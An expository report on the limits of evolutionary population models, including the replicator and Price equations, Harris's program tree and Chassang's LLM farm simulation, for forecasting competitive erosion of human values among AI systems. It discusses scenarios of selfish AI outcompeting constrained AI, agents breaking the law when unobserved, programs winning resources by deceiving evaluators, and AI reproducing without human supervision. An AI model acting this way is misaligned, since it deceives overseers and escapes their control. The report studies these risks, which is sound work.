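# Limits of simple population models for forecasting the erosion of human values among AI systems

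## The models and the forecasts drawn from them

Evolutionary population models of artificial intelligence sort AI systems into competing kinds and track how common each kind becomes as people copy some systems more than others. The mathematics comes from biology, where researchers developed it in the twentieth century to follow genes and behaviours through populations of living things. AI safety researchers mainly use these models to study how competition affects systems that serve human values. Such systems may be at a disadvantage because they turn down some profitable tasks, spend computing power on checks, or wait for a person to approve a step that a rival would take without asking. If this makes people less inclined to copy them, they may become less common than systems without these constraints.

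Most of these models are toy models, deliberately simplified to show how a mechanism works. The modeller groups AI systems into types and treats all systems of one type as identical. Each type has a fitness, which is the rate at which people copy it, deploy it or use it as the basis of later systems. Time advances in generations, each one a round of copying and selection. A generation has no fixed length in days or years, so anyone using such a model to forecast a date has to supply the length separately.

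### Value erosion

In *AI Governance*, an essay on how humanity can manage the arrival of advanced AI, Dafoe (2020) named the worry "value erosion". He starts with developers in an intense race, who cut corners on safety because it reduces performance. The same logic applies to anything else people value that slows a competitor down, and his present-day examples are privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly. In the long run, competition could spread countries, companies or autonomous AI systems that lock in bad values. He credits earlier work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a 2004 essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, on "greedy patterns", and the economist Robin Hanson, whose *Age of Em* describes a scenario in which most value disappears unless it suits an ongoing market competition among AIs.

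A handbook chapter by Dafoe (2022) gives a small real example. Mark Zuckerberg's prepared notes for a congressional hearing included the reply that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The argument has a general form, in which someone would like to have a good thing but expects to lose to a rival who does without it.

History seems to be evidence against value erosion, since technology and rivalry between states have long advanced together and people on the whole live better and freer than they did. Dafoe answers that life did not obviously improve after the Neolithic revolution, so improvement is not inevitable. He adds that the gains since the industrial revolution may have come about because machines made human labour more productive and states grew rich and strong by having educated, free citizens who supported them. AI that replaces labour instead of complementing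 it could remove that cause. This argument weakens the historical evidence against value erosion but is not itself evidence for it, and Dafoe grants that the mechanisms need much more work.

The forecasts also depend on a trade-off between human values and competitive success, which does not always exist. Car makers advertise safety because buyers pay extra for it, and competition in a market like that strengthens that value.

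Dafoe's term "value erosion" covers whole countries and economies. Population models track things that can be counted, so this report uses the term more narrowly, to mean a lasting fall, caused by competition, in the share or influence of AI systems whose behaviour serves human values. This excludes temporary dips and falls with other causes, such as a law that bans a cautious product.

### From natural selection to a forecast

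Competition among AI systems amounts to natural selection if it meets the standard test, which the biologist Richard Lewontin gave in 1970. The population must have variation (its members differ), heredity (descendants resemble what they descend from) and differential reproduction (some variants leave more descendants than others because of how they differ). The test does not require genes or a desire to reproduce.

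AI systems fairly easily meet the conditions for evolution by natural selection. Developers release models that differ in their training, goals and restrictions. A new model often inherits data, code or weights from an older one, and even a model trained from scratch tends to reuse an architecture that worked. Some models attract far more users than others. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes much the same conditions in terms of lineages, each consisting of a system and all its descendants. Lineages replicate through deployment and distillation (training a new model on an older one's outputs), vary through training, and compete for computing resources, capital and attention.

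In the best-known forecast of this kind, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will tend to make the most influential AI systems selfish. A system is selfish in this sense if it acts in ways that spread its own information at the expense of others, including humans, whatever its motives. His first premise is that competition among companies and states may become the dominant force in AI development, strong enough to weaken the effect of safety measures. His second is that natural selection usually favours selfish variants, and altruism survives only in special circumstances.

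Hendrycks imagines companies that give AI agents goals along with side-constraints. One company instructs its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when doing so would help and go unnoticed. It performs better, so people copy it. A developer cannot stop this by building an altruistic system, because somebody else will build a less altruistic one that outcompetes it. Hendrycks argues that speed makes the problem worse, since several AI generations might pass in a few minutes, and millions or billions in one human lifetime.

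Hendrycks also considers the biological exceptions. Animals help others that can repay them or that share their genes, and groups of cooperators can outcompete other groups. He doubts that any of this would protect people. Humans would have little to offer a far more capable system in return. They are also not its kin, so loyalty to kin or group might lead AI systems to cooperate with one another and exclude humans. He puts more hope in incentives, built-in constraints that work like a conscience, and institutions.

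He cites the Price equation, the general bookkeeping formula for evolutionary change, but does not calculate with it. He uses it to show that selection needs no biology, that descendants need only resemble their predecessors, and that Lewontin's conditions have a formal basis. He gives no figure for the strength of selection, no starting share and no date. In his summary, the basic conditions make selection certain and leave only its intensity open.

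That summary leaves out which traits selection favours. Lewontin's conditions would also hold in a market where customers drop every system that harms them, and selection there would favour systems that serve people. That selfish systems have higher fitness is a separate premise. Hendrycks supports it with examples (the unscrupulous agent, cuckoos, lions that kill their rivals' cubs) and with his reading of AI development so far, in which performance has repeatedly taken priority over transparency and control. He does not measure the difference in fitness. He also counts the choices of developers and customers as part of natural selection, arguing that competition forces those choices. This interpretation is open to dispute.

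### The replicator equation and the Price equation

A numerical forecast needs a figure for the fitness difference and a rule that turns it into shares. The simplest rule is the replicator equation. In its discrete form, one step per generation, it reads:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) · fᵢ / F(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the share of type i in the population at generation t, and fᵢ is that type's fitness. F(t) is the population's mean fitness, the sum of each type's fitness multiplied by its share. Dividing by F(t) keeps the shares summing to 1. Subtracting the old share from both sides gives the change over one generation, xᵢ(t) · (fᵢ − F(t)) / F(t). A type's share grows exactly when its fitness exceeds the current mean, and it grows in proportion to the difference. In continuous time, where fitness is a rate of growth, the rule becomes dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − F).

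Only relative fitness affects the types' shares of the population. If every type's fitness doubles, the average fitness F doubles too and the shares stay the same. With two types, it is easiest to work with the odds, which are one type's share divided by the other's. F cancels in this division, so each generation multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two fitnesses. The natural logarithm of that ratio is the selection coefficient, s, which equals the difference in log fitness between the types per generation.

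Unlike the replicator equation, the Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s, includes a term for change between parent and offspring. It tracks the population average of a trait z. If z is 1 for a system that serves human values and 0 for one that does not, the average is the share of systems that serve human values.

Z(t+1) − Z(t) = Cov(f/F, z) + Σ wᵢ(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

On the left, Z(t) is the average of the trait at generation t. The selection term, Cov, is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness f/F over the current population. It is positive when types with more of the trait tend to have higher relative fitness, and negative when they tend to have lower. The transmission term is the sum (Σ) over all types on the right, where zᵢ is the trait value of type i, zᵢ′ is the average value among that type's offspring, and wᵢ = xᵢfᵢ/F is the fraction of the new generation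 whose parents were of type i. It covers whatever happens between parent and offspring, such as mutation in biology or retraining and redesign in AI.

The new average is Σ wᵢzᵢ′ because each type contributes to the new generation in proportion to wᵢ. Subtracting the old average, Σ xᵢzᵢ, and then adding and subtracting Σ wᵢzᵢ splits the change into two terms. The first, Σ (wᵢ − xᵢ)zᵢ, equals the covariance because relative fitness averages to 1 across the population. The second, Σ wᵢ(zᵢ′ − zᵢ), is the transmission term.

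The Price equation assumes nothing about biology or AI. It is an identity, true of any population for which one can write down who descends from whom. This makes it very general but rather weak as a forecasting tool. Someone who knows the fitnesses and the offspring can use it to split one generation's change into two parts. It doesn't determine what the covariance will be ten generations later, so any forecast needs extra assumptions about that.

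Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the equation as a step toward his own model, in which AI systems design their successors along a branching tree of possible programs while humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. He also substitutes fitness for z. If offspring never differ from their parents, the transmission term vanishes and mean fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by F. Variance is never negative, so mean fitness never falls, but this is no longer guaranteed if offspring can differ from their parents. The result for identical offspring is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930.

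### A running example

A simple model has two types of AI system. The constrained type gives up some fitness to serve human values, and the unconstrained type does not. The constrained type has 0.95 times the fitness of the unconstrained type and starts with 90 percent of the population. These are round numbers chosen for illustration, not measurements.

The starting odds are 0.90 to 0.10, or 9. Each generation multiplies them by 0.95, so after n generations they are 9 × 0.95ⁿ. The share is odds / (1 + odds). The selection coefficient is the natural logarithm of 0.95, about −0.051.

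| Generation | Odds, constrained to unconstrained | Share of the constrained type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 90% |
| 10 | 5.39 | 84% |
| 25 | 2.50 | 71% |
| 43 | 0.99 | 50% |
| 50 | 0.69 | 41% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 5% |

The constrained type falls to half when 9 × 0.95ⁿ equals 1, at n = ln 9 / 0.0513, or about 43 generations. Its decline speeds up from less than half a percentage point in the first generation to about 1.3 points per generation near the midpoint. Someone who watched only the first ten generations would see a drift from 90 to 84 percent and might well attribute it to noise.

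The Price equation gives the same first step. Mean fitness at the start is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.955. The selection term is 0.9 × 0.95 / 0.955 − 0.9, or −0.0047. The transmission term is zero, because each type has only offspring of its own kind. So the share of systems that serve people falls from 0.9000 to 0.8953. Mean fitness rises toward 1, as Fisher's theorem requires, entirely because these systems are displaced. Fitness here measures how much people copy a system, which can be high even if the system is not good for them.

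A small transmission term would change the forecast. Suppose developers retrain 4.5 percent of the unconstrained type's offspring into constrained systems in every generation. When constrained systems make up 90 percent of the population, this exactly cancels their loss from selection, and their share stays constant.

The date of the halfway point, generation 43, depends on how long a generation lasts. Lo and Zhao take an AI generation to be one cycle of training and deployment, lasting roughly three months to a year, which puts the halfway point about 11 to 43 years away. If a generation lasts one minute, which is closer to what Hendrycks has in mind for systems that edit their own code, the same selection arithmetic puts it less than an hour away.

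The smooth curve depends on assumptions that went in by hand:

1. There are two types, and no new type ever appears.
2. Fitness is constant. The constrained type has 0.95 times its rival's fitness in generation 1 and still has it in generation 100, however much the market, the law or the AI systems themselves have changed by then.
3. Copying is exact.
4. No one plans. No developer, regulator or AI system notices the trend and acts on it.
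5. The modeller knows the cost of serving human values, and knows it to be 5 percent.

The population is also large enough that chance plays no part. A verbal argument like Hendrycks's doesn't depend on the exact size of the selective disadvantage, but it does require the disadvantage to persist across generations, with nobody both willing and able to offset it.

### Alignment as insurance

Lo and Zhao, who work on finance and evolutionary models at MIT, start from the same Darwinian premises, but their answer depends much more on conditions. The individuals in their model are AI instances, each a fixed amount of computing power sufficient to run one copy of a reference model. Instances that share a heritable policy form a lineage, such as one developer's family of models. An aligned instance gives up a fraction c of its resources to provide a service to humans, while a self-directed instance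 uses all of its resources to replicate itself. A lineage's type is the probability, a, that its instances take the aligned action. When a lineage has very many instances, a is also the share of them that take that action. A single lineage can therefore mix the two behaviours, whereas each type in the running example had only one.

Alignment can survive in this model because lineages suffer shocks and need restoration. Instances of one lineage share weights, data and infrastructure, and with probability p per generation a shock hits all of them together. The lineage can do some of the restoration without help, which gives each instance h_A offspring. An instance that humans restore gets a further h_H offspring. Human help reaches an aligned instance with probability q, the targeting accuracy (written s in the paper), and a self-directed instance with probability 1 − q. At q = 1 humans help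 only aligned instances, and at q = 0.5 they help both kinds equally often.

In a normal generation a self-directed instance has m offspring and an aligned one has m(1 − c). Humans may add a reward worth a fraction B of m, which they aim with the same accuracy. On average, then, an instance leaves this many offspring:

| Action | Shock generation (probability p) | Normal generation (probability 1 − p) |
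|---|---|---|
| Aligned | q·h_H + h_A | m(1 − c + qB) |
| Self-directed | (1 − q)·h_H + h_A | m(1 + (1 − q)B) |

Because growth compounds, the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of its growth factor, which may not be the one with the most offspring in an average generation. A single generation with no offspring ends a lineage, however well it did before, and the logarithm reflects this because log 0 is minus infinity.

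The mechanism is easiest to see with perfect targeting (q = 1), no self-restoration (h_A = 0) and no rewards (B = 0). A lineage's long-run growth rate is then

p·log(a·h_H) + (1 − p)·log(m(1 − c·a)).

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives p/a = (1 − p)c/(1 − c·a). The solution is a = p/c, capped at 1. For p = 0.05 and c = 0.10, which Lo and Zhao use in one of their simulations, the optimal aligned share is 0.5.

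The same simulation has h_H = 1 and m = 1.5. In this simple case these two numbers raise or lower every lineage's growth rate equally, so they do not affect which share is best. A lineage with a = 0.5 grows at a log rate of 0.302 per generation, compared with 0.285 for a fully aligned lineage and 0.261 for one with a = 0.1. The fully self-directed lineage has the most expected offspring, 1.425 per instance against 1.379 for the half-aligned one, but it dies out at the first shock. With a 5 percent chance per generation, that shock comes on average in generation 20. Alignment works here like insurance, reducing growth in normal times by an amount that depends on c and benefiting the lineage after a disaster.

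Outside this favourable case the payout shrinks. Still without rewards, and for any q above one half, the best aligned share is

a = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − q)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r, where r = 2q − 1.

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. In the paper, the three terms are called hedge, leakage and substitution. Leakage is the human help that reaches self-directed instances, which benefit without having given up anything for it. Substitution is the lineage's ability to repair itself, which makes human help less worth securing. With p = 0.05 and c = 0.10, the best share drops from 0.5 to 0.38 when targeting accuracy falls from 1 to 0.9, and it reaches zero at an accuracy of about 0.74. With perfect targeting, the best share reaches zero once the lineage's own restoration capacity is about 53 percent of what humans provide.

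If humans help both kinds of instance equally, selection favours zero alignment, even where aligned work has made humans richer and better able to support AI, because every lineage receives that support but only the aligned ones bear the cost of producing it. Rewards shift selection towards alignment. When r·B is at least c, the extra reward in normal generations covers the whole cost, and selection favours full alignment.

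The hedge depends on instances of a lineage choosing their actions independently. If they all acted alike in each generation, mixing would bring no advantage. The ratio p/c also depends on how a generation is defined, as Lo and Zhao point out, because p and c are both per-cycle quantities.

The running example is this model with no shocks, no rewards and c set to 0.05. An aligned instance then leaves 0.95 times as many offspring as a self-directed one in every generation, and alignment falls toward zero. Adding back a 5 percent chance of a shared failure, with perfect targeting and no self-restoration, makes p/c equal to 1, and selection then favours full alignment even though c is still 0.05.

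## A fixed list of possible traits

The running example has two types because the modeller wrote down two. The replicator equation can shrink a type's share toward zero, but it cannot add a third type. A type's next share is its present share multiplied by fᵢ / F, so a share of zero stays at zero, however fit the type would have been. Every forecast from the equation therefore divides the population among types that the modeller thought of at the start.

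With only two types on its list, the running example could end in only one way, with the unconstrained type taking over.

### A third type arrives

Suppose that at generation 50 a developer releases a system that serves human values and is also more capable than its rivals. Its constraints still lower its fitness, but its extra capability more than makes up for this, and its fitness is 1.05 times that of the unconstrained type. It starts at 1 percent of the population, and the shares of the two older types shrink proportionally.

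The unconstrained type then makes up 58.5 percent of the population, so the ratio of the newcomer to the unconstrained type is 1 to 58.5. This ratio grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation. The two types are equally common after ln 58.5 / ln 1.05 generations, which is about 83, or generation 133 overall.

| Generation | Original constrained | Unconstrained | New constrained | All constrained | Two-type forecast for constrained |
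|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40.5% | 58.5% | 1.0% | 41.5% | 40.9% |
| 75 | 15.4% | 80.0% | 4.6% | 20.0% | 16.1% |
| 100 | 4.3% | 80.0% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 5.1% |
| 133 | 0.5% | 50.2% | 49.3% | 49.8% | 1.0% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 0.0% |

The combined share of constrained systems falls to a low of about 17 percent near generation 87 and passes 90 percent again around generation 178. The three-type model therefore forecasts only a long dip, whereas the two-type model forecasts value erosion, even though the original two types have the same fitnesses in both.

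A pessimist could reasonably reply that whoever builds a capable constrained system also shows others how to build it without the constraints. If the constraints still reduce fitness by 5 percent, an unconstrained version that enters at 1 percent of the population in generation 200 overtakes the constrained original about 89 generations later. Another advance by a developer who keeps the constraints could then reverse the trend again. The direction of the trend at any given time depends on the order in which designs arrive and the gaps between them, and the replicator equation includes neither.

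### Mutation among known types

Modellers usually fix this by letting offspring differ from their parents. They keep a finite list of types and add a matrix Q of the probabilities that a parent of one type has an offspring of another. A type that has no members at the start can then appear if it is on the list and some sequence of mutations leads to it.

Suppose that in the original two-type example 1 percent of each type's offspring switch to the other type. The constrained type no longer dies out. It settles at about 16 percent of the population, whether it started at 90 percent or 1 percent. If 0.1 percent of offspring switch, it settles at about 2 percent, and if 5 percent switch, at about 39 percent. The long-run forecast now depends on the mutation rate and no longer on the starting share.

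The population settles into a fixed distribution of types because every generation repeats the same operation. Harris, reviewing the standard biological model, writes this operation as multiplication by a fixed matrix A = QF, where F (in this formula only) holds the fitnesses of the types. Some mix of types grows under this multiplication without changing its proportions. If that mix has a larger growth factor than any other pattern, the population converges to it. This is a reasonable description of a gene with a few known variants. For AI systems, it means that the modeller's initial matrix already determines the final mix. That mix cannot include the more capable constrained system of generation 50 unless the modeller listed it as a type at the start.

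Game theorists have a related fix that uses choice instead of mutation. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) describes how the replicator equation can arise from imitation. An agent meets another at random and adopts that agent's strategy with a probability that depends on how well the strategies do. Agents can't copy a strategy that no one uses, so absent strategies stay absent. In "innovative" dynamics, the agent instead picks a candidate from the list of all possible strategies, including unused ones, and adopts it if it does better. New strategies can then appear, but again only from the list.

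This change also weakens the conclusion, which holds under the replicator equation, that a strategy dies out if it always has a lower payoff than some rival. Innovative dynamics tend to favour rare strategies, because a good but unused strategy can start to spread from nothing, and in some games this lets an inferior strategy keep a substantial share. Mertikopoulos and Viossat found that imitation can have the same effect if agents look at several others before choosing whom to copy. Under some of these rules, two equally good strategies move towards equal shares, and if one has a small enough handicap, its share stays near one half. A developer who shortlists one system of each kind before choosing which to build on might behave somewhat like this. Whether a 5 percent handicap is small enough depends on the rule, so whether the constrained type dies out depends on how people choose what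 to copy as well as on the handicap.

### Designs that never repeat

Harris drops the finite list for two reasons. First, he calculates that the number of possible programs that fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits. Most would crash or loop forever, but even if only a minuscule fraction worked, there would be far too many to list. Second, biological mutations are small and roughly reversible, while an AI system that designs its successor might produce something that barely resembles itself. He therefore places programs on an infinite one-way tree, where each program has one parent and appears in only one generation. Because every generation consists entirely of new programs, the population can't settle into a fixed mix.

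In a model like this, a program's own fitness is a poor guide to its long-run success. Biologists call a milder version of this problem "survival of the flattest". Suppose the unconstrained type has fitness 1 and passes on a working design to 90 percent of its offspring, while the constrained type has fitness 0.95 and does so for 99 percent. The number of working programs then multiplies by 0.90 per generation for the unconstrained type and by 0.94 for the constrained type, so the less fit type wins because it is copied more faithfully.

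On the tree, Harris replaces fitness with the lineage exponent. Start with one unit of program n, and let Zₙ(s) be the total quantity of its descendants s generations later. The lineage exponent is

gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s grows without limit.

The lineage exponent is a lineage's average growth factor per generation over the very long run, computed as the geometric mean of the lineage's mean fitness in each generation. A program with fitness 1.3 whose descendants all have fitness 0.9 has a lineage exponent of 0.9. A program with fitness 0.95 whose descendants all have fitness 1.1 has an exponent of 1.1. After ten generations the first has about 0.5 units of descendants and the second about 2.2, although the first started with much higher fitness. In some trees the average never settles, and Harris then works with upper and lower limits.

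A descendant's exponent can never exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes everything the descendant produces. Harris illustrates the consequence with a tree in which every program has two equally likely successors, one fitter and one less fit. The first program has fitness 1, its successors have 1.5 and 0.5, and the size of the change halves at each later step. The line that always takes the fitter branch approaches fitness 2. A lineage that takes the less fit branch even once can never approach that limit, so it eventually shrinks to a negligible share, even if all its later steps are upward.

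None of this guarantees that fitness rises. Harris's simplest counterexample is a single line of programs in which each program designs exactly one successor and fitness falls towards zero. Each generation contains only one program, so selection has no variation to act on. The covariance term in the Price equation is therefore zero in every generation, and the transmission term accounts for the whole decline. Harris finds this counterintuitive, because one would expect a capable designer to avoid building worse successors, but he notes that a temporary loss of fitness could be a necessary step towards a better design.

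To restore the familiar result, he needs an extra condition called "η-locking". Every program must have at least a fixed probability η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only further locked copies. If fitness also has an upper bound, the population's mean fitness approaches the highest fitness the tree can reach, and almost all programs end up close to it.

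The proof compares growth rates. Suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2 and η is 1 percent, and consider all locked programs with fitness above 1.99. At least one such line exists, and it grows by a factor of more than 1.99 per generation. Programs outside this group grow more slowly. Some have fitness of at most 1.99. The rest are unlocked and send at least 1 percent of their offspring into the group, so each leaves at most 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 offspring outside it. The locked group therefore takes over, and the same argument works for thresholds closer to 2.

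A weaker condition, under which each program has probability η of producing some successor at least as fit as itself, guarantees only a lower bound on the long-run average. Mean fitness can keep oscillating above and below that bound. The upper bound on fitness is also necessary. If fitness can rise without limit, a line of ever fitter programs can keep outnumbering all the older locked copies while most of its own offspring fail. Mean fitness then becomes very large even though much of the population has fitness zero.

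Developers do something like locking when they archive a model's weights and can redeploy them, but a locked copy in Harris's sense must also keep attracting the same resources forever, which few old models do. Harris acknowledges that his tree excludes merged codebases and partial reuse of earlier systems, both of which would let separate lineages rejoin. The theorem is also only about fitness, and a program that wins resources by deceiving its evaluators counts as fit. We can't use the theorem to tell whether human values erode without knowing whether the fittest reachable programs serve people, and a tree of unknown designs doesn't include that information.

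### Many designs under one label

The labels "aligned" and "not aligned" do not necessarily behave like types, even though together they cover every possible design. A modeller might still propose them as a way to avoid listing every program, since any new system, including the newcomer at generation 50, would fall under one or the other.

For a label to behave like a type, offspring have to inherit it. Harris calls a trait heritable if every possible successor of a program with the trait also has it. But inheritance only stops systems from leaving the group. Others can still enter, because a program without the trait may design a successor that has it. The number of systems with a label in the next generation is therefore the sum of two flows:

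offspring of labelled systems that keep the label + offspring of other systems that acquire it.

If the second flow is not zero, the fitness of the labelled systems does not determine how fast the group grows. In the example where 1 percent of offspring switch, suppose the constrained type holds 10 percent of the population. Its own offspring would make up about 9.5 percent of the next generation, and entrants from the unconstrained type would add about 0.9 percentage points, so the group would grow to about 10.4 percent despite its lower fitness. Harris's simple growth formula holds for the whole population and for complete lineages, which no outsider can join because each program has only one parent. Aligned systems do not form a lineage, because developers can train an aligned model from a misaligned one, or the reverse.

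Even with perfect inheritance and no entrants, the model's forecast can be wrong if systems with the same label differ in fitness. Take the running example again, with 90 percent aligned systems whose average fitness is 0.95, but suppose half of them have fitness 0.90 and the other half 1.00, the same as their unaligned rivals. In the first generation the aligned share falls from 90 to 89.5 percent, as before. After ten generations it is 86 percent instead of 84, a difference that would be hard to notice. By generation 50 it is 82 percent, where the original model gives 41, and it stays there because the less fit aligned systems have almost disappeared and the rest are as fit as their rivals. A modeller who had measured the aligned systems' average fitness perfectly would still have forecast that alignment would nearly disappear.

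A label can serve as a type without introducing error if all systems under it have the same fitness and the same chance of producing offspring with each label. Real labels meet this condition only approximately. Splitting aligned systems into high-cost and low-cost types would fix the last example, but the modeller would then need to know in advance which differences between designs matter, which is the same problem that any fixed list has.

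*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) lets us compare a short list of types with a population that can invent its own. Chassang set up a game in which AI agents grow barley or hops, trade to make beer, and decide how much of it to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. In his mathematical version, a type is a set of yes-or-no commitments about sharing with humans and about which partners to refuse. The replicator equation favours "norm enforcers", which share with humans and reject any partner whose commitments are weaker than their own. A few selfish mutants can trade only with one another, so they die out. If enforcers give away half their beer, they repel any invasion by selfish mutants who make up less than a third of the population.

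He then ran the game with 100 farms for 100 rounds, using an OpenAI language model to make the decisions. Each farm followed a written constitution of up to ten principles and revised it every round based on its results. Farms that invested more were more likely to pass their constitutions on to new farms. All farms in a run began with the same constitution, which included a commitment to give humans at least half the beer. Over the whole run, humans received about 14 percent of the beer when the farms began as simple altruists and 27 percent when they began as norm enforcers. But by the last 20 rounds, alignment averaged roughly 6 percent from every one of these starting points.

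The constitutions rarely turned selfish in one step. Principles about humans became weaker or conditional, or notes on seed yields displaced them, and many late constitutions still contained some partial rule about sharing. The yes-or-no list could not represent these intermediate versions. But Chassang's results suggest that the list was not the only source of error. He got a better forecast with the same two types by making the population finite and letting mutations recur. This model predicted that norm enforcers would lose in the long run, because repeated mutations can eventually produce enough selfish farms to tip the population toward selfishness, and enforcers recover from a small minority much less easily than selfish farms do.

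Chassang next added a "pragmatic" enforcer, a type that shares and excludes others only when enough of the population does the same. In a two-type model with suitable thresholds, a population of pragmatic enforcers survives at least half the time in the long run, as mutation becomes very rare. In the simulation, a constitution approximating this type raised the humans' portion to 33 percent, the best result he obtained, but alignment still declined. He suspects that the model's equal mutation rates were too optimistic, because there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover a lost one. The experiment covers one invented economy, and he set the replacement and mutation rates high to keep it affordable, so it is weak evidence of how fast real markets would change. It does show that adding a type can change a model's conclusion about alignment.

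### Many traits at once

A modeller can describe each system by a set of numbers, such as its price, its speed and how often it refuses a request, instead of assigning it to a type from a list. As these traits evolve, new combinations can arise without anyone having named them. Biologists have studied models like this and found that with many traits the forecasts can become chaotic. A tiny difference in starting conditions then eventually leads to very different outcomes, even though the model contains no randomness.

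Ispolatov and Doebeli (2013), in *Chaos and Unpredictability in Evolution*, distinguish these models from ones that track the shares of a fixed set of types. Fixed-type models can be chaotic too, but the population never moves beyond the initial set. In their own model a population has d traits, and competition between two individuals depends on all of them. If xᵢ is now the value of trait i, it evolves as

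dxᵢ/dt = Σ bᵢⱼxⱼ + Σ aᵢⱼₖxⱼxₖ − xᵢ³.

The b and a coefficients describe how the traits jointly affect competition, and the last term keeps traits from growing without limit. Since nobody knows the true coefficients, the researchers drew them at random, made 50 systems for each number of traits, and ran most of the systems from four starting points. To detect chaos, they changed the population slightly and measured how fast the changed and original paths separated.

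Chaos became common at around 15 traits and predominated at around 35. Above 75 traits, practically every system was chaotic. Chaos required both that an individual's success depend on the traits of the others around it and that the traits interact. When each trait evolved independently of the others, the population always settled down.

Evolution is much more likely to come to rest when there are few traits. Doebeli and Ispolatov (2017), in *Diversity and coevolutionary dynamics in high-dimensional phenotype spaces*, used a simpler version without the products of traits. About 85 percent of random systems with two traits came to rest, compared with 81 percent for three traits and 74 percent for four, and the share falls to zero as the number of traits grows. They also let the population split into several coexisting lineages. In spaces with few traits, evolution was usually simple with a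 small number of lineages, often kept changing with an intermediate number, and became simple again once lineages had filled the available niches. This suggests that a crowded market might be easier to forecast than a half-filled one, at least until a new kind of trait opened more niches.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI. An AI system easily has 75 properties that could affect how widely people use it, but no one has established how many matter separately or how strongly they interact. Ispolatov and Doebeli argue that since nearly all their many-trait systems are chaotic, any realistic one probably is too. That inference holds only if real systems resemble randomly drawn ones. If price and capability decide most purchases, a market may behave like a system with two traits, even if the products differ in many others.

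### When a short list is enough

The best defence of the short list is that many forecasts do not look very far ahead, and a new type usually starts small and needs time to matter. In the three-type example, the two-type model leaves out the new type, yet ten generations after its arrival the forecast for constrained systems is 29 percent and the true figure is 31 percent. An error of that size would rarely change a decision. But after 50 generations the forecast is 5 percent and the true figure is 20 percent.

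Chaotic models also allow some short-range forecasting. Ispolatov and Doebeli started two populations, each with 150 traits, 0.001 apart and plotted two dimensions of their paths. The paths looked identical for a long time before they separated and moved to entirely different regions. But the populations had been diverging from the start, mostly in directions the plot did not show. Someone who tracks one or two traits of AI systems could therefore have a good forecasting record shortly before the forecasts fail, with little warning in the data. Forecasts of virus variants have a similar weakness when a new variant appears.

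The larger the advantage a newcomer might have, the less far ahead a short list of traits can be trusted. The time a newcomer needs to overtake the leader is the logarithm of the leader's initial lead, divided by the newcomer's selection coefficient. In the running example, a newcomer that starts at 1 percent takes 83 generations with a 5 percent advantage, ten with a 50 percent advantage, and six with double the leader's fitness. With Lo and Zhao's generation lengths, six generations last between a year and a half and six years.

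## No designers and no agents that plan ahead

A year and a half is long enough for developers, customers and governments to notice a trend and respond to it, but the replicator equation leaves out their response. It represents people's decisions to buy or deploy a system only through that system's fixed fitness. The AI systems in the model also can't plan ahead by working out what their selectors reward and changing their behaviour to match.

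Even a crude human response can overturn the forecast. Suppose regulators penalize the unconstrained type once the constrained share falls below 70 percent, cutting the unconstrained type's fitness from 1 to 0.90. This happens in generation 27. The constrained type is fitter from then on, and its share is back at 90 percent by generation 53. If the regulators take another 20 generations to act, the constrained share first falls to 45 percent and does not return to 90 percent until generation 92. Both falls are temporary, so neither counts as value erosion.

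### Domestication and blind selection

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answer Hendrycks by pointing out that people choose which AI systems to copy. In *The Selfish Machine*, their paper in *Philosophical Studies*, they accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this makes selfish systems likely. They think selfishness tends to come from blind selection, in which no one chooses who reproduces. In a summary under the same title, Boudry (2025) gives the example of dogs, which evolved under human breeders who removed aggressive animals and are mostly friendly.

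The two philosophers take their test for domestication from biology, where an animal counts as domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats pass only partly, since most choose their own mates. AI systems pass, because companies decide which models to develop and release. Boudry argues that competition between companies does not change this, because they compete to give customers what they want. Airlines, for example, compete hard, and flying has become much safer. Even hostile states want weapons that obey them. Both philosophers agree with Hendrycks on one point: superintelligent systems could gravely endanger human societies if they "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

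The airline example is weaker than it looks. Passengers pay for safety because they would die in a crash, but AI customers have less reason to pay for a constraint that mainly protects other people.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026. In their "breeder" scenarios, humans set the criteria and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment. One of their ecosystem examples is Tierra, a digital world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. It produced parasites, and parasites of those parasites, although no one had selected for either. Müller, Szathmáry and Steels think some current methods are moving toward the ecosystem scenario, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding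 agents rewrite their own code. Boudry objects that human-made coding tests still determine which of those agents have offspring. Harris's model also mixes the two, since humans set fitness while AI systems create the designs.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also directly criticise the comparison with domestication. Boudry quotes their objections and answers them one by one in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. Quillette published a version of his essay in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and he says in *What Does AI Want?* that he condensed it into a commentary for PNAS.

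One objection is that no single breeder is in charge. When anyone can download a model's weights, the model is cheap to copy and modify, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry replies that this was also true of crops and dogs, which thousands of people bred without any central programme. Since breeders want different things, he expects having many of them to make it less likely that AI systems all become selfish.

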